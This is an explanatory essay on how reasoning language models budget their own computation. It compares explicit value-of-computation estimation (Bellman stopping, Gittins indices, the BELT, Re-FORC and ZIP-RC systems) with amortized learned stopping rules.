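# Amortized and explicit metareasoning: must a network that budgets its own computation estimate what computation is worth?

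## What it means for a network to budget its own computation

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Developers measure the trace in tokens, the word fragments that the model generates one at a time. The same model may write 300 tokens on one problem and 10,000 on another. Since every token takes time and costs money, the model is in effect budgeting its own computation. Metareasoning is deciding which computations to perform and when to stop. A budgeting policy is whatever in a system maps its current state to a decision to continue, stop or change how it computes.

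A trained network might implement such a policy by estimating what further computation is worth and continuing while that outweighs the time and resources required. Or training might have given it rules that respond to easily computed signals (the problem looks hard, the answer has stopped changing) without representing the worth of anything. The two can look identical from outside. The difference matters to people who hope to build AI systems without goals of their own, because the first arrangement might put a small goal-directed part inside such a system.

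The variation is easy to observe. In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) ran a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 on several benchmarks without interfering with its reasoning. The model averaged 1,453 tokens per question on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 11,155 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

Commercial developers have handed most of this choice to the model. Claude decides for each request whether to think before answering and how much, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Steering thinking*. This adaptive thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2. Developers who wanted thinking on Claude Opus 4.5 had to set a token budget for it, but every Claude 5 model returns an error if given one, according to the model list in Anthropic's *Thinking*. OpenAI reports that its models may use a few hundred reasoning tokens on one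 problem and tens of thousands on another, and that they use fewer on simple tasks at every setting. Gemini models also adjust their reasoning to the complexity of the request by default, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*.

Users of all three keep two controls. One is an effort or thinking level, which nudges the model towards more or less reasoning without fixing an amount. In economic terms, it resembles a price on computation. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* says that effort in its coding tool also governs how many files Claude reads and how much it verifies. The other control is a cap on total output. Google describes its version as a hard cutoff that doesn't change how the model allocates its thinking, so a model that hits the cap may return an incomplete answer or none.

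None of this establishes how the model chooses. Google refers to the complexity of the request. Anthropic also mentions complexity, but adds that Claude determines "whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer". Complexity is a cue that takes little computation to assess and correlates with the value of thinking, while improvement in the answer is part of that value.

### The value of computation

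The usual definition of a computation's value comes from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. It is the expected improvement in the eventual decision minus the cost of the computation. In the book's ideal procedure, as Liu summarises it in *Rational Metareasoning* (1999), an agent keeps performing the available computation with the highest value until every value is negative, and then acts. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when I. J. Good proposed controlling chess search this way and J. E. Matheson framed the choice of computations as a decision problem. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same trade-off to language models.

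For a model answering a question, let a right answer be worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and let λ be the price of computation per token. The value of writing n more tokens and then answering is

V(n) = (expected chance of a right answer after n more tokens) − (chance of a right answer now) − λn.

Suppose each token carries a penalty of 0.00005, so that 1,000 more tokens carry a penalty of 0.05. If those tokens would raise the chance of a right answer from 0.60 to 0.70, their net value is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, and the model should continue. If they would raise it from 0.75 to 0.77, their net value is 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03, and the model should stop.

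A computation that cannot change the answer uses resources without any benefit. Suppose a model is 90 percent sure of a sum and checks it. A passed check may raise its confidence to 99 percent and a failed one may lower it, but if the model would give the same answer in both cases, it is still right nine times in ten and the check has wasted tokens.

Nor does a hard problem always repay more thinking. Tan and colleagues also ran their models with the reasoning stage skipped, which allows a rough calculation of what thinking bought. These are the figures for the seven-billion-parameter model, with the last column worked out from the others:

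| Benchmark | Accuracy without and with thinking | Tokens without and with thinking | Points gained per 1,000 extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 87.6%, 92.3% | 268, 1,687 | 3.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 78.0%, 93.0% | 781, 4,100 | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 19.2%, 47.5% | 688, 8,447 | 3.6 |
| AIME 2025 (competition problems) | 26.7%, 40.0% | 1,352, 15,024 | 1.0 |

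The model used the most tokens on AIME, where accuracy rose least per token. If every 1,000 tokens must add five percentage points to be worthwhile, as assumed above, thinking is not worthwhile on any of the four benchmarks. If the threshold is halved, thinking is worthwhile on all of them except AIME. This calculation is crude because it averages over whole traces, and the first thousand tokens may improve accuracy far more than the last. AIME also has only fifteen questions, each worth 6.7 points, so the gain there amounts to two questions. Still, a policy based only on difficulty could not account for differences in the gain per token.

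### Looking one step ahead

A model that considers only the value of the next step can stop too early, even if that value is correct. Suppose the next 1,000 tokens would raise the chance of a right answer only from 0.60 to 0.61, because the model is still setting up an equation, and the 1,000 after that would raise it to 0.80. If we subtract 0.05 for the computation in each block, the first block alone has a net value of 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04, but the two together have a net value of 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. The model should therefore compare the payoff of answering now with the continuation value, which is the expected net payoff of computing further and then stopping at the best time. Here the payoff of answering now is 0.60 and the continuation value is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, so the model should continue.

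In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald used a shortcut they called the single-step assumption, which treats each computation as if it were the last. They showed that the assumption is "untenable in general", but their program for the board game Othello used it and soundly beat a standard search that examined many more positions. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever a rule based on this assumption continues computing, the best possible rule does too, so a rule based on the assumption can stop too early but never too late.

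A small problem from the same paper shows the failure exactly. An agent must choose between two options. The first succeeds half the time. The second succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, and the two rates are initially equally likely. Before choosing, the agent may simulate the second option as often as it likes, but each simulation reduces its total reward. The evidence from these simulations depends only on the lead, which is the number of successes minus the number of failures. Each extra point of lead doubles the odds that the second option is the better one.

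At a lead of one those odds are two to one, and the second option has an expected success rate of 0.556. One more simulation either succeeds, which raises the rate to 0.600, or fails, which returns the lead to zero and leaves both options at 0.500. These outcomes have probabilities of five-ninths and four-ninths, so they average 0.556 again. Because a single further simulation gains nothing, the one-step rule stops, however small the deduction for each simulation. But with a deduction of 0.006 per simulation, the best rule continues until the lead reaches two in either direction. Its continuation value from a lead of one is 0.562, which exceeds 0.556 only because the rule can continue after a failure.

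Looking only one computation ahead can greatly reduce performance. *Learning to select computations*, by Callaway, Gul and colleagues, gives the example of an emergency manager who runs simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may never be reassuring enough to justify not evacuating a city, while two or three might be. The paper also tests a simpler task, deciding when to stop gathering evidence and predict an outcome. Its learned method scored 20.3 percent better on average than the one-step rule in cases where the best policy made more than one observation. Much of the later theory concerns the difference between the value of one computation alone and its value when more can follow. Sezener's *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) defines separate values for an agent that can compute no further and for one that can compute indefinitely,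 and *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) still separates one-step value from the value of computations that become possible later.

### Setting a budget in advance and stopping during the work

A model can fix its budget before it starts, or it can decide along the way when to stop. Deciding along the way has an advantage in principle, because it can use information that only the computation reveals. In the two-option problem, at the same cost of 0.006, the best fixed budget is three simulations, which leaves the agent 0.022 better off than choosing without simulating. Stopping when the lead reaches two leaves it 0.028 better off. That rule takes 3.6 simulations on average, but some runs end after two, and there is no upper limit on the number a run can take.

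Tan and colleagues compared the two decisions in language models. They describe both with one function, which takes the question and the reasoning so far and returns whether to exit. Deciding during the work means calling the function after each chunk of reasoning, while deciding in advance means calling it once, with an empty or ready-made thought in place of the reasoning, so that the question is the only input specific to the problem. They then applied methods designed for stopping midway to the decision at the start.

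The results were uneven. One method asks the model to state its confidence and skips thinking if that confidence is high enough. On the seven-billion-parameter model, it cut tokens on GSM8K by 59 percent and lost 2.8 points, but it lost 18.2 points on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Another method looks at the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of a trial answer. It never lost more than half a point on any benchmark, largely because it seldom skipped thinking. The average GPQA answer shrank only from 8,447 tokens to 8,269. Methods that used the model's internal quantities generally did better than those that asked it questions, though not reliably. The researchers attached all of these monitors from outside, so the results show how little information there is at the start, but not how well a model trained to budget could use it.

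Current products combine the two kinds of decision. Claude may skip thinking on a request, a choice made in advance, and may think again between calls to outside tools, after receiving each result.

### Explicit and amortized metareasoning

Explicit metareasoning means budgeting computation by estimating the value of each available option and choosing the best. Callaway and colleagues built a clear example, an algorithm that estimates the value of each computation it could perform next. The estimate combines the gain if this computation were the last, the gain if the agent could learn everything relevant, and the resources the computation would use. The algorithm performs the computation with the highest estimate and stops when none is worth more than stopping.

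In amortized metareasoning, a network budgets its computation through a learned mapping from state to decision. Training balances accuracy against length by rewarding right answers and penalising length, and it leaves the network with a disposition to stop in some states and go on in others. The term comes from accounting, where a firm pays for something once and spreads the expense over years of use. The approach is appealing partly because estimating values also takes computation, enough that Sezener expects perfect metareasoning often to do worse than none.

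Whether metareasoning is explicit or amortized depends on what the system does when it runs, not on whether it learned. Callaway and colleagues' algorithm is explicit even though it learned the weights on its ingredients from experience. Being explicit doesn't guarantee good performance. On a task of choosing among several options, their algorithm scored 0.654, close to the best possible score of 0.660. They also trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. It scored 0.58, slightly below the simple one-step rule at 0.60.

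Nobody wrote down a trained language model's policy, and "explicit" could mean several things, some stronger than others. We distinguish three grades.

- **Grade 1: value information can be decoded.** A researcher can train a probe, a simple predictor that reads a quantity from a network's internal activations, to recover the value of further computation. The network need not use that information for anything.
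- **Grade 2: an estimate of value is in use.** Something inside the network stands for what more computation is worth, and changing it changes stopping as a value should. Raising the estimate prolongs the work, and a matching rise in the price cancels the effect.
- **Grade 3: values of several options are computed and compared.** The network holds separate scores for, say, continuing, checking, starting afresh and answering, and the highest score determines what it does. A single estimate tested against zero reaches grade 2 but not this.

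A household thermostat shows how much a policy can achieve without the upper two. Setting it to 20 degrees may give the best possible balance between comfort and fuel use, if whoever chose the setting calculated that balance. The thermostat only compares the room's temperature with the setting, and does not estimate what another minute of heating would be worth.

A simple counter can act as the thermostat in the two-option problem. It adds one for each simulated success, subtracts one for each failure, and stops at plus or minus two. At a cost of 0.006 per simulation, no policy does better, even one that calculates every continuation value in full. The counter even meets grade 1, because the lead it tracks exactly determines the value of computation in this problem, and anyone who knows the formula can calculate that value from the lead. This is a reason not to give much weight to grade 1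 alone.

Grade 2 needs a more careful test, because pushing the counter from zero to two makes it stop, just as lowering an estimate of value would. Changing the penalty per simulation distinguishes the counter from a system that estimates value. If the penalty falls to 0.003, or the stakes of the choice double while the penalty stays at its original value, the best rule is to wait for a lead of three. A system that compared an estimate of value with the penalty would adjust on its own, but the counter keeps stopping at two until someone resets it or further training does.

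## The explicit view: estimate what more thinking is worth, then choose

Defenders of the explicit view hold that a system that must budget well across many problems and different penalties for computation should estimate the payoff of answering now and the value of continuing to think, then compare them.

### The Bellman equation for stopping

Let s stand for the question and the reasoning trace so far, and let p(s) be the chance that an answer given now would be right. If the model writes its trace in blocks of k tokens, at a price of λ per token, the best it can do from s is

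V(s) = max{ p(s), E[V(s′)] − λk }.

This is a Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman. Its terms have these meanings:

- V(s) is the highest expected payoff still available from s. It leaves out the tokens already written, since no later choice can recover them.
- p(s) is the payoff of answering now, since a right answer is again worth 1.
- s′ is the state after one more block. The model samples its text, so s′ can turn out in many ways, and E averages over them.
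- λk is the charge for that block.
- max selects the larger of the two payoffs, so the model stops when answering now is at least as good as going on.

The average is of V(s′) rather than p(s′) because the model will face the same choice again after the next block. The expression E[V(s′)] − λk is the continuation value.

The equation defines V in terms of itself, but capping the length of the trace makes it solvable. The model must answer at the cap, so V equals p there, and earlier values can be calculated by working backwards. Suppose a model has room for two more blocks, each with a charge of 0.05, and its current answer has a 0.60 chance of being right. Half the time, the first block will show that the model's approach works. Its chance of being right will then rise to 0.70, and a second block would raise it to 0.95. The other half of the time, the approach will fail and the chance will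 fall to 0.50, which a second block would raise only to 0.52.

After a success, going on yields 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, which beats 0.70. After a failure, going on yields 0.52 − 0.05 = 0.47, so the model should stop and keep 0.50. The average of 0.90 and 0.50 is 0.70, and subtracting the charge for the first block gives a continuation value of 0.65. Since this exceeds 0.60, the model should start the first block. A rule that looked only one block ahead would stop, because the first block adds a charge of 0.05 and leaves average accuracy at 0.60. Committing to both blocks in advance would yield 0.635, which is 0.015 less than the continuation value because the model couldn't quit after a failure.

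*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the same recursion for networks that refine an answer internally up to a maximum depth. *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) adds that the best stopping rule has to depend on the model's state when another step is worthwhile in some of the states it reaches but not in others. The version in *Search as Computation Allocation* covers systems that can choose among several computations, so the second term becomes the best value among those computations. Solving that version exactly is generally as hard as the search problem the system was trying to shorten, so practical systems use estimates.

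A learned rule can produce the same decisions as the equation, as the counter did in the two-option problem. So the argument for estimating values must be that estimates make things possible that a rule tied to one cue does not.

### The same confidence can call for different decisions

A model that is unsure of its current answer may be about to find a better one, or it may be stuck. In *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026) treat stopping as a metareasoning problem because the right decision differs between these two situations even when the model is equally unsure.

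A forecast of the final result is also insufficient by itself. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, imagine two traces that each have a 50 percent chance of ending in a right answer. In one, the answer available now is right with probability 75 percent, and in the other with probability 25 percent. They write the value of carrying on to the natural end of the trace as

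(chance that the final answer is right) − (chance that the current answer is right) − λ × (expected further tokens).

With 1,000 tokens to go and a penalty of 0.00005 per token, the formula gives 0.50 − 0.75 − 0.05 = −0.30 for the first trace and 0.50 − 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 for the second. These are lower bounds on the value of continuing, because a model that continues can still stop before the natural end.

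Zhou and colleagues prove that a fall in an accurate forecast isn't a sign that further reasoning will do harm. The forecast already averages over everything that continuing might do, so its expected next change is zero whether the extra reasoning helps or hurts. Only the gap between the forecast and the accuracy of the current answer shows which to expect.

They then separated the two quantities in an experiment. They chose 90 points in the traces of a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 where the model already had the right answer to a mathematics problem. At each point they inserted a sentence claiming that the model had made an error and that some wrong answer was correct. When they forced an answer immediately, it was right in only 32.2 percent of cases. In this case, the low chance of being right was a reason to keep thinking, because the model ended up right 93.6 percent of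 the time when they let it continue, compared with 94.4 percent without the misleading sentence.

The same experiments put an upper limit on the accuracy any stopping rule could add. The researchers simulated a rule that knew the right answers and stopped each trace at its best point. On problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, with traces capped at 4,096 tokens, this rule raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 for a seven-billion-parameter one, while saving 39 percent of the tokens. In that setting, good stopping mostly saves tokens, so the decision to stop depends heavily on how much a saved token is worth.

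Understanding the comparison doesn't guarantee a good estimate of it, either. Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor to detect when further reasoning was likely to make the current answer worse, and stopped the reasoning when it did. For the smaller model, this rule lowered accuracy from 77.3 to 74.5 percent and saved only about 7 percent of the tokens.

### Changing the price without retraining

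Someone had to reset that counter whenever the penalty per simulation changed. A system that predicts what computation will achieve can keep its predictions when the penalty changes, because the penalty doesn't affect whether 1,000 more tokens would produce a right answer.

Ni and colleagues built a system called BELT on this principle. They left a reasoning model unchanged and trained a probe on its internal activations to predict whether the current answer is right, whether the final answer will be right, whether a right answer will appear at any later point, and whether the current answer matches the final one. They then fitted a linear stopping rule, with as few as five or six parameters, to these predictions. If the penalty on computation changes, only this rule has to be refitted, which an ordinary processor can do.

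The main comparison was with OS-Pruner, a system trained end to end on accuracy minus a penalty for tokens used. OS-Pruner needs a separately trained controller for each penalty rate, and the comparison covered five rates. On five mathematics benchmarks outside the training data, with a loss of one percentage point in accuracy allowed, BELT saved 54 percent of the tokens used by OLMo-3-7B-Think. The five OS-Pruner controllers saved 50 percent and took about 55 times as much processor time to train. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, BELT saved 46 percent and OS-Pruner saved 45 percent.

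The researchers could also read the fitted rule directly. When the penalty on computation was high, the rule stopped where the predicted accuracy of the final answer was low relative to that of the current one, which is close to the comparison that Zhou and colleagues recommend. The researchers also tried training BELT's probe directly on the net payoff, from a random starting point, but it collapsed into always stopping or never stopping. A policy that nearly always makes the same choice gets almost no signal about the alternative, whereas every wrong prediction gives an error to learn from. OS-Pruner's controllers did learn useful policies from the net payoff, so the collapse isn't inevitable, but predictions seem to be easier to learn.

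BELT is weaker evidence for the rest of the explicit view. Its recommended version fits one rule for a single penalty on computation, then adjusts only the rule's threshold when the penalty changes. The rule uses the probe's internal features as inputs, not the four predictions. This works about as well as refitting the rule, which supports learning reusable predictions, but adjusting a threshold on a learned feature is quite different from comparing values.

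### One scale for stopping, resampling and switching

Besides stopping or continuing, a reasoning system may be able to abandon a trace and start a new one, or pass the question to a larger model. A low confidence score doesn't help it choose among these options, but an estimate of value can if it puts every option on the same scale as the system's current answer.

The standard way to build such a scale comes from a problem in economics called Pandora's box, which Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. An agent faces several closed boxes, each with a known opening fee and a known distribution of prizes. It may open as many as it likes but keeps only one prize. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives an example in which the agent has already found a prize of 10. Box 1 contains 14 with probability one-half, and box 2 contains 18 with probability one-fifth. Each box is otherwise empty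 and costs 1 to open.

Opening box 1 and then stopping would gain ½ × (14 − 10) − 1 = 1 on average. The same calculation for box 2 gives 0.6, so a one-step rule opens box 1 first. But the agent does better by opening box 2 first, then box 1 if box 2 is empty. That order yields 11.4 on average, while the reverse yields 11.3.

Weitzman's solution gives each box a reservation value, which is the prize in hand at which the agent would be indifferent between stopping and opening the box. It is also known as the Gittins index, after the statistician John Gittins, who developed the more general theory. For a prize v, an opening fee c and an index g, it satisfies

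E[max(v − g, 0)] = c.

For box 1, ½ × (14 − g) = 1 gives an index of 12. For box 2, ⅕ × (18 − g) = 1 gives 13. The best policy is to open the unopened box with the highest index, and to stop once the best prize found so far exceeds the index of every unopened box. Each index depends only on its own box, so adding a box doesn't require recalculating the others.

For a language model, a box can be a fresh attempt at the question, a continuation of an existing trace or a call to another model. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) uses the method to decide when to stop drawing new answers, treating each draw as one of many identical boxes. The mathematical guarantee requires that the boxes be independent and that the agent know each prize distribution beforehand, conditions that language models don't meet. Scully and Terenin describe applications where the index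 performs well without a guarantee of optimality, and recommend it as a design principle. A reasoning model that uses the index still has to forecast its own success to obtain the distributions.

### Re-FORC: forecasting the return on further tokens

Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues built such a forecaster in *Re-FORC* (ICML, 2026). Given a question and a partial trace, it predicts the expected reward at each of a range of additional token budgets. In their experiments, the reward is whether the answer is right.

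To make the training data, they had models from the open Qwen3 family write full traces of up to 8,192 tokens on a collection of mathematics problems. They cut each trace at regular intervals and sampled the model's answer at each cut to estimate its success rate there. The answers at a later cut also show what more thinking would have achieved from an earlier one. For example, answers sampled at 3,072 tokens show what 2,048 more tokens would have achieved from a cut at 1,024. The researchers therefore didn't have to generate new continuations for every starting point and length, though they still list the resources needed to collect the data as a limitation.

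The forecaster is a small module attached to the reasoning model, whose weights stay fixed. It condenses the activations from one of the model's last layers and produces two positive numbers, α and β, for each budget from zero to 8,192 tokens in steps of 512. These numbers define a Beta distribution, which is a probability distribution over the range from 0 to 1. Its mean, α/(α + β), is the forecast probability of success. Values of 6 and 4 give a forecast of 0.6, and values of 60 and 40 give the same forecast with much less uncertainty. The stopping rule uses only the mean.

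Suppose the forecast is that t more tokens will produce a right answer with probability p. A right answer is worth 1, so the improvement on a payoff of g in hand would be 1 − g, and it would occur with probability p. Setting p(1 − g) equal to the charge λt gives the index:

g = 1 − λt/p.

The system calculates g for each budget and continues thinking if the highest value exceeds the estimated reward of the best answer it already has. The table below applies the formula to three invented forecasts, first with the earlier penalty of 0.00005 per token and then with double that penalty.

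| Further tokens | Forecast chance of success | Index at λ = 0.00005 | Index at λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4,000 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

With the lower penalty per token, the best plan is 2,000 more tokens, with an index of 0.80. If the current answer has an estimated reward of 0.70, the system continues. With the higher penalty, the best index falls to 0.60 and the system stops. The forecasts stay the same, so nothing needs refitting. Forecasting several budgets also protects against not looking far enough ahead. If the current answer had an estimated reward of 0.78 and the penalty were the lower one, a system that considered only 1,000 more tokens would stop, while one that also considered 2,000 would continue.

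The formula's weakness, when applied to a single trace, is that it assumes the system can tell whether the new answer is right and will keep the old one if it isn't. If the old answer has a 0.70 chance of being right, the formula puts the gain from 2,000 more tokens at 0.50 × 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.05. Without a way to check, replacing an answer that is right 70 percent of the time with one that is right 50 percent of the time lowers the chance of being right by 0.20, even before the 0.10 deduction for tokens. Tests can provide this check for a computer program, but on many questions the system has only its own estimates.

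The system uses the same index to make its other choices. It starts a fresh trace when the index of an empty trace exceeds the best reward so far. If several models are available, each with its own price per token and its own forecasts, the system uses the one with the highest index. The most flexible version keeps several partial traces, extends the one with the highest index by one block, and then recalculates.

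Zabounidis and colleagues tested early stopping on four mathematics benchmarks. For the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Re-FORC used 26 percent less computation on average than fixed cutoffs, with the same accuracy. It also used 21 percent less than DeepConf, a method that abandons a trace when the model's confidence over the preceding 512 tokens falls below a set level. Because DeepConf stops traces that look weak, this comparison doesn't show how Re-FORC would compare with a confidence threshold that stops once the answer looks good enough.

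The larger gain, 9.9 percentage points over confidence-based methods, is an average across three models in a different setting, where the system could draw up to 32 traces per question on three sets of competition problems. At the highest level of computation, Re-FORC beat the strongest version of DeepConf by 13.9 points with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 8.4 with the four-billion and 7.5 with the eight-billion. In this setting Re-FORC also uses its forecasts to rank the finished traces, so part of the gain may come from choosing better among answers. At budgets below about 25,000 tokens, switching among partial traces was less efficient than finishing each one before deciding whether to draw another.

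When the system chose among models, its peak accuracy was 1.7 points higher than that of the eight-billion-parameter model alone, and it matched that model's accuracy with up to 12 percent less computation. It mostly sampled the smallest model at the lowest budgets and used all three at the highest.

The way Re-FORC divided its tokens may best illustrate the difference between the value of more thinking and the difficulty of a problem. As the penalty for using tokens rose, Re-FORC devoted a smaller share of them to the hardest problems, those the model solved less than half the time. A rule that always gives harder problems more thought would have kept devoting tokens to them. However, the forecaster is sometimes overconfident, and then the system keeps sampling on questions that the underlying model can't solve.

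### ZIP-RC: predicting reward and length together

Re-FORC estimates how likely success is for a given number of tokens. *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces ZIP-RC, which jointly predicts a trace's outcome and remaining length at every token.

It makes its prediction using a spare part of the model's output. At each step, a language model produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Vocabularies usually include reserved entries that never appear in text. Manvi and colleagues arranged some of these entries in a grid, with ranges of reward along one side and ranges of remaining length along the other. The grid's scores, converted into probabilities, form a joint distribution over reward and remaining length. It might give,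 for example, a 20 percent chance that this trace will end with a high reward within the next 1,000 tokens. The software prevents the model from generating the reserved entries, and the prediction requires no second model or extra pass through the network.

The researchers generated about 100,000 training traces on mathematics problems, two per problem. At every point in a trace, the target was the grid cell matching both the trace's eventual reward, as scored by a learned verifier, and the number of tokens remaining. A second term in the training objective penalised changes to the text the model would otherwise write.

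The joint distribution of success and length contains information that separate forecasts of each do not. Suppose a trace has a 50 percent chance of ending well and a 50 percent chance of finishing within 2,000 tokens, and otherwise runs to 16,000. The successful continuations could be all the short ones or all the long ones, and the separate forecasts would be the same either way. But stopping the trace at 2,000 tokens would keep every success in the first case and none in the second.

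Knowing the expected reward of an attempt is also not enough to decide whether another attempt is worthwhile. If every attempt is certain to score 0.6, three attempts are no better than one. If each instead has a 60 percent chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0, the expected reward is still 0.6, but the best of three independent attempts scores 0.936 on average.

ZIP-RC uses the predictions to choose a sampling action, meaning which traces to extend, which to pause and how many new ones to begin. For each candidate action it calculates

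utility = E[best reward] − β × (α × E[total tokens] + (1 − α) × E[longest trace]).

The first term is the expected reward of the best trace in the set. Total tokens measure computation, while the longest trace determines the delay, because traces can run in parallel. β sets how heavily both count against reward, and α divides that weight between computation and delay. (These are unrelated to the α and β of the Beta distribution in Re-FORC.) For each action, the program also searches for the best point to cut off unfinished traces. It then takes the action with the highest utility and repeats the calculation at intervals as the predictions change.

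The paper's headline gain, on the competition problems in AIME 2024, is up to 12 percentage points over majority voting, in which a system samples several answers and returns the most common. On a mixture of easy and hard problems, the gains ranged from 1.2 to 5.3 points. The table compares accuracy at roughly matched levels of computation and delay, with delay weighted more heavily than computation. The middle column in each group shows a simpler version of ZIP-RC that uses the same predictions to discard any trace whose expected reward falls below 0.4.

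| Model | AIME 2024: voting, fixed cutoff, highest utility | Mixed problems: voting, fixed cutoff, highest utility |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.1%, 43.3%, 65.8% | 91.0%, 88.9%, 92.2% |
| LFM2-1.2B | 49.6%, 57.5%, 60.9% | 83.8%, 85.8%, 86.0% |
| LFM2-350M | 26.9%, 21.7%, 38.8% | 68.8%, 67.8%, 74.1% |

The comparison with the fixed cutoff is the most relevant to the explicit view, because the two versions use the same information differently. Choosing by utility scored higher in all six cases, though by only 0.2 points for LFM2-1.2B on the mixed problems. The test would be stronger with more than one cutoff level. The cutoff version also used somewhat less computation and time on two of the three models. Some of the advantage over majority voting has little to do with budgeting. Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.4 percent on AIME 2024 when it drew three answers and weighted them by its own learned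 assessment, a gain of about half the full improvement from 53.1 to 65.8 percent.

The predictions behind these results were far from exact, but evidently good enough to improve the allocation. At the start of a trace, the average distance between the predicted distribution and the one measured from 256 actual traces was 0.46, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. At the end of a trace, Qwen3-1.7B's predictions correctly classified 88 percent of answers as right or wrong.

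### Where the comparison takes place

Estimating values takes computation of its own, but Re-FORC and ZIP-RC keep this small by learning to forecast during training, where most of the work of estimation is done. Re-FORC's module uses activations that the reasoning model has already computed, and ZIP-RC adds only a light calculation on an ordinary processor. Both still choose among options at run time.

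That choice happens mostly outside the network. In Re-FORC, the reasoning model is frozen and does not receive the penalty for computation as an input. A separate program reads the forecasts, calculates each index and chooses what to run next. ZIP-RC's network produces its own forecasts, but Manvi and colleagues wrote the utility formula, and outside code evaluates it and selects the traces. Each system as a whole therefore meets grade 3, but its network contributes only the forecasts.

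The forecasts also required training. Zabounidis and colleagues started from the view that current models cannot predict the marginal benefit of further computation. Manvi and colleagues partly tested this by freezing the model and training only its final output layer. The distance between predicted and measured distributions rose from 0.46 to 0.63, and the share of wrong answers that the predictions caught fell from 82 to 12 percent. The frozen version still helped when delay mattered most, but it wasted computation when computation was the main concern. BELT and Re-FORC, which use more elaborate readers, obtained useful forecasts from frozen models. Ordinary reasoning models therefore contain some of the relevant information, but that meets only grade 1.

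Reasoning models that learn to budget from rewards and length penalties aren't trained to predict what the next 2,000 tokens would achieve, and they aren't given a formula for comparing options. Re-FORC and ZIP-RC show that explicit budgeting works and can take little computation when designers build it in. They provide no evidence that a network would develop it on its own.

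## The amortized view: learn when to stop without estimating values

Defenders of the amortized view hold that a network can budget its computation well with a learned rule alone, and that estimating the value of every step might take more computation than it saves.

A stopping rule also needs less information than value estimates provide. A model should continue whether the net value of another 1,000 tokens is 0.02 or 0.40, because only the sign affects the decision. In the two-option problem, the counter always stopped at the right moment without representing this value.

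### The regress

A model that estimates the value of each block of reasoning before writing it must also decide how carefully to make the estimate, which is another decision about how much to compute. It could estimate the value of a more careful estimate, but that takes computation too. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015) describe this as an infinite regress, in which each problem takes more computation to solve than the one below it.

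They study agents that plan while the world changes, such as a Mars rover choosing what to do as a sandstorm approaches. At each moment the rover can plan further or take the action its current plan recommends, and either choice has drawbacks. The best choice depends on the state of the world and on how far the planner has got. Metareasoning is therefore itself a planning problem, with a separate state for every combination of world state and planner state. If the world has 1,000 possible states and the planner passes through a million internal configurations before reaching a solution, the metareasoning problem has a billion states.

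Lin and colleagues proved that if the planner takes T steps, this larger problem can be solved in time polynomial in T. But the method in their proof runs the planner to the end and records every configuration along the way, so the agent has already solved the original problem before it decides whether to think about it. A faster method may exist for particular planners, but the proof doesn't provide one. It also assumes that the agent knows in advance how the planner will progress.

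This theorem sets an upper limit on the difficulty of optimal metareasoning, so it doesn't quite prove that optimal metareasoning is harder than optimal reasoning, as Sezener claims. That would require a lower limit. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) give better evidence in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*. They imagine a newspaper company with delivery fleets in three cities and a program that improves each fleet's routes the longer it runs. The company knows exactly how much each hour of computation would save. With five hours available, it can save at most 2.5, for instance by giving the first city three hours and the second city two. With six hours, it should give all six to the third city and save 4. The extra hour changes the whole plan, so the company can't find the best allocation by adding one hour at a time.

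Conitzer and Sandholm proved that problems of this kind are NP-complete, which means that the running time of every known algorithm that solves them all can grow very rapidly with the size of the problem. The difficulty disappears if every hour spent on a city saves less than the hour before. But many algorithms need setup time before they improve anything, just as a model may have to write out an equation before solving it. In a second problem, an agent chooses which of several options to evaluate before picking one. This is NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult as the first kind, even when each option can be tested only once and can only be worth −1, 0 or 1.

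These results have limited bearing on language models because they concern exact solutions, and the hardness proofs concern dividing effort among several problems or options. A model deciding whether to extend one trace has only two choices, and a rough estimate may work well. Lin and colleagues also built approximations that take little computation, look one step ahead and need no training. These did well where metareasoning could help most. Explicit metareasoning is therefore still possible, although the regress rules out doing it perfectly.

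Sezener makes a similar point by comparing three ways to adjust a neural network's weights. Changing them at random takes almost no computation and works worst. Newton's method calculates the best local step each time, which takes a lot of computation. Stochastic gradient descent takes rough steps and often gets furthest, because it can take many of them with the computation needed for one Newton step. By the same reasoning, imperfect metareasoning can work better than either perfect metareasoning or none.

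Training is one way to get a good approximation that takes little computation at run time. Re-FORC and ZIP-RC use training for their forecasts, and the amortized view moves the comparison of options into training as well.

### A value of computation used only in training

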